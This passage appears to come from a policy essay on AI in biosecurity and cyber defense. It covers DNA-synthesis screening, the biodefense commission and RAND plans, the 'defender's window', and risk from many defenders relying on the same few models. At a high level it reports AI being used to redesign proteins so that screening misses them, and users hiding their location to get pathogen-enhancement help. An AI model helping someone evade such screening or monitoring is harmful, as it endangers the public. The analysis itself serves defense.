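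One successful attack is enough to confirm that a program has a flaw, but confirming that it has none requires ruling out every possible attack. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification, can cover all possible inputs at once. AI could make these proofs easier to write. They would still guarantee only what the specification includes, so they wouldn't stop an attacker who got a password from an employee.

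Biologists have no test for an unfamiliar genetic sequence that is as quick as running a program. Whether the sequence would cause disease may depend on how it behaves inside a living body, and finding out can take months of experiments, some of them dangerous. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the bioengineer Drew Endy and colleagues asked, but did not answer, whether it is easier to prompt an AI model to design a new harmful biological function or to use AI to detect one.

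The difficulty of checking also holds back attackers. Chan and colleagues found no published study in which researchers had confirmed that a new human pathogen designed by AI worked. They add that a sequence isn't dangerous just because it is new. An attacker would have to test a design, and testing takes equipment, people and time, all of which can leave evidence for investigators. In software, by contrast, attackers can check their work as quickly as defenders can.

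Defenders can sometimes act without first judging whether a biological agent is dangerous. A sequencing network can flag an agent because it is spreading quickly, before anyone knows what it does. Respirators and clean air require no judgment about the pathogen. That judgment matters most before a release, when there is no outbreak to measure.

Screening DNA orders is the main example. Companies that make DNA for laboratories compare each order with lists of known dangerous sequences. Chan and colleagues describe DNA synthesis as a natural control point because it turns a design on a computer into a physical molecule. Screening is also a form of overarching protection, since a check at the supplier protects every place an attacker might choose. But the comparison can miss a sequence that looks different and does the same harm. Researchers at Microsoft showed in 2025 that AI could redesign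 dangerous proteins so that most commercial screening missed them. A patch then closed much of the gap, but not all.

*Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that fixed lists can't keep up if new organisms become easy to design. The alternative is to predict what a sequence would do rather than check what it resembles. AI may be good at this, but it would have to learn from examples of harmful functions, which an attacker would also want.

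### Two plans for biodefense

Two American plans from the summer of 2026 propose using AI against biological attacks. Since 2021, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a privately funded group of former senior policymakers, has promoted an "Apollo Program for Biodefense", a list of technologies meant to prevent pandemics. In July the commission added AI as its sixteenth priority. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls for AI that spots unusual patterns in human, animal and plant disease data, speeds up diagnosis and drug design, and helps investigators tell whether an outbreak was natural or deliberate. It also recommends screening wherever a digital design could become physical material, and secure facilities for testing models before their release.

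Identifying the source of an attack more reliably would strengthen threats of retaliation, at least against states, but it would do less to deter a group whose members expect to die.

The commission also expects AI to strengthen the other fifteen technologies on its list, so AI, the new priority, depends on the old ones. Better analysis of disease data helps little if nobody collects the data, and a vaccine designed faster still needs a factory to make it. The July update sets no budgets or deadlines for any of this.

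RAND's August strategy combines nine measures. Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, and one expands checks on materials and their buyers. Two aim to detect misuse by monitoring AI use and sharing warning signs between companies and governments. The other three are meant to deter attackers by detecting outbreaks early, identifying their source and responding quickly.

Sharing warning signs could help because a plotter might ask one company's AI a question, order material from a second company and hire a third company's laboratory, and each would see only something ambiguous. Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* notes that such signs can form a recognizable pattern when somebody analyzes them together. Suppose one customer in a million is planning an attack, and each warning sign is ten times as common among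 plotters as among honest customers. The odds that a customer is a plotter are then about 1 in 100,000 after one sign and about 1 in 1,000 after three independent signs. About 999 of every 1,000 customers who show all three signs would still be innocent, so the pattern can justify little more than a phone call.

A lone amateur may have to get past most of the nine measures, but a state program can bypass both the access restrictions and the material checks. For that reason, RAND relies on deterrence and detection. It also warns that some safeguards will take years to build and that several lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone. Lead author Steph Guerra thinks AI has not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*.

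### Could AI cap the worst outcomes?

Most uses of AI described here make successful attacks rarer. Repairing flaws, screening DNA orders and watching for misuse all do this, but none limits the damage from an attack that gets through. Of RAND's nine measures, probably only early warning and a fast outbreak response could limit that damage. As in the earlier worked example, a tenfold rise in attacks would cancel the benefit of stopping 90% of them.

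Some AI tools could help to enforce a cap on losses. Software that noticed an intruder within seconds could disconnect one part of a network before the attack reached the rest, as protective devices did at the French border when the Spanish grid failed. Following the NCSC's advice to isolate damaged systems, keep tested backups and practice recovery would also limit losses. In biology, AI could start the response sooner, but respirators, clean air and eventually vaccines would have to limit the losses. Without them, an earlier warning would do little to reduce harm.

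Whether defenders can prepare in time depends on how long they stay ahead. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI says the world is in a "defender's window," a limited period in which defenders can have strong AI before attackers widely do. The period may be short. Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step attack in three of ten attempts. About three months later, in July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it completed a 32-step simulated attack once in ten attempts. Three months would be enough time for a well-run company to install several rounds of updates, but far too little to build factories or a national stockpile of respirators.

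Giving defenders stronger AI sooner can also help attackers, since the two sides need many of the same abilities. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its AI to help make pathogens or toxins more dangerous. The disclosure shows that monitoring catches some misuse but doesn't show how much it misses, and the company can't monitor models that run on other people's computers. In an analysis cited by Chan and colleagues, 61.5% of the biological tools that reviewers classed as potentially dangerous were already fully open-source.

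Restricting access can also hurt defenders. According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers told reporters that limits on OpenAI's program for defenders put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Early access also tends to go to large companies, which need it least. Guerra proposes letting qualified scientists use the most sensitive biological data and everyone else use the rest. That seems sensible, but most of the data is already public.

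The danger most relevant to a cap is that many defenders may rely on the same few models. In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to obtain a license before providing its two most advanced models to any foreigner. The company couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. Defenders who depended on those models lost them on the same day, and an attacker who knew of such a shutdown could strike that day.

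Shared blind spots are harder to see. Two independent reviews that each miss a tenth of the flaws in a program leave only 1% undiscovered. If both use the same model, or models trained on the same examples, they may miss the same tenth. Shared software can also fail without an attack. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and hospitals, airlines and banks all had to recover at once. A cap that depends on one model could likewise fail everywhere on the same day.

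Defenders can reduce this risk by using models from different developers and by keeping staff who can work without them. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries negotiate guaranteed access, pool computing power with their neighbors and keep open-weight models as a backup. A foreign government can't switch off a model that a power company already runs on its own computers, but attackers can keep a copy just as easily.
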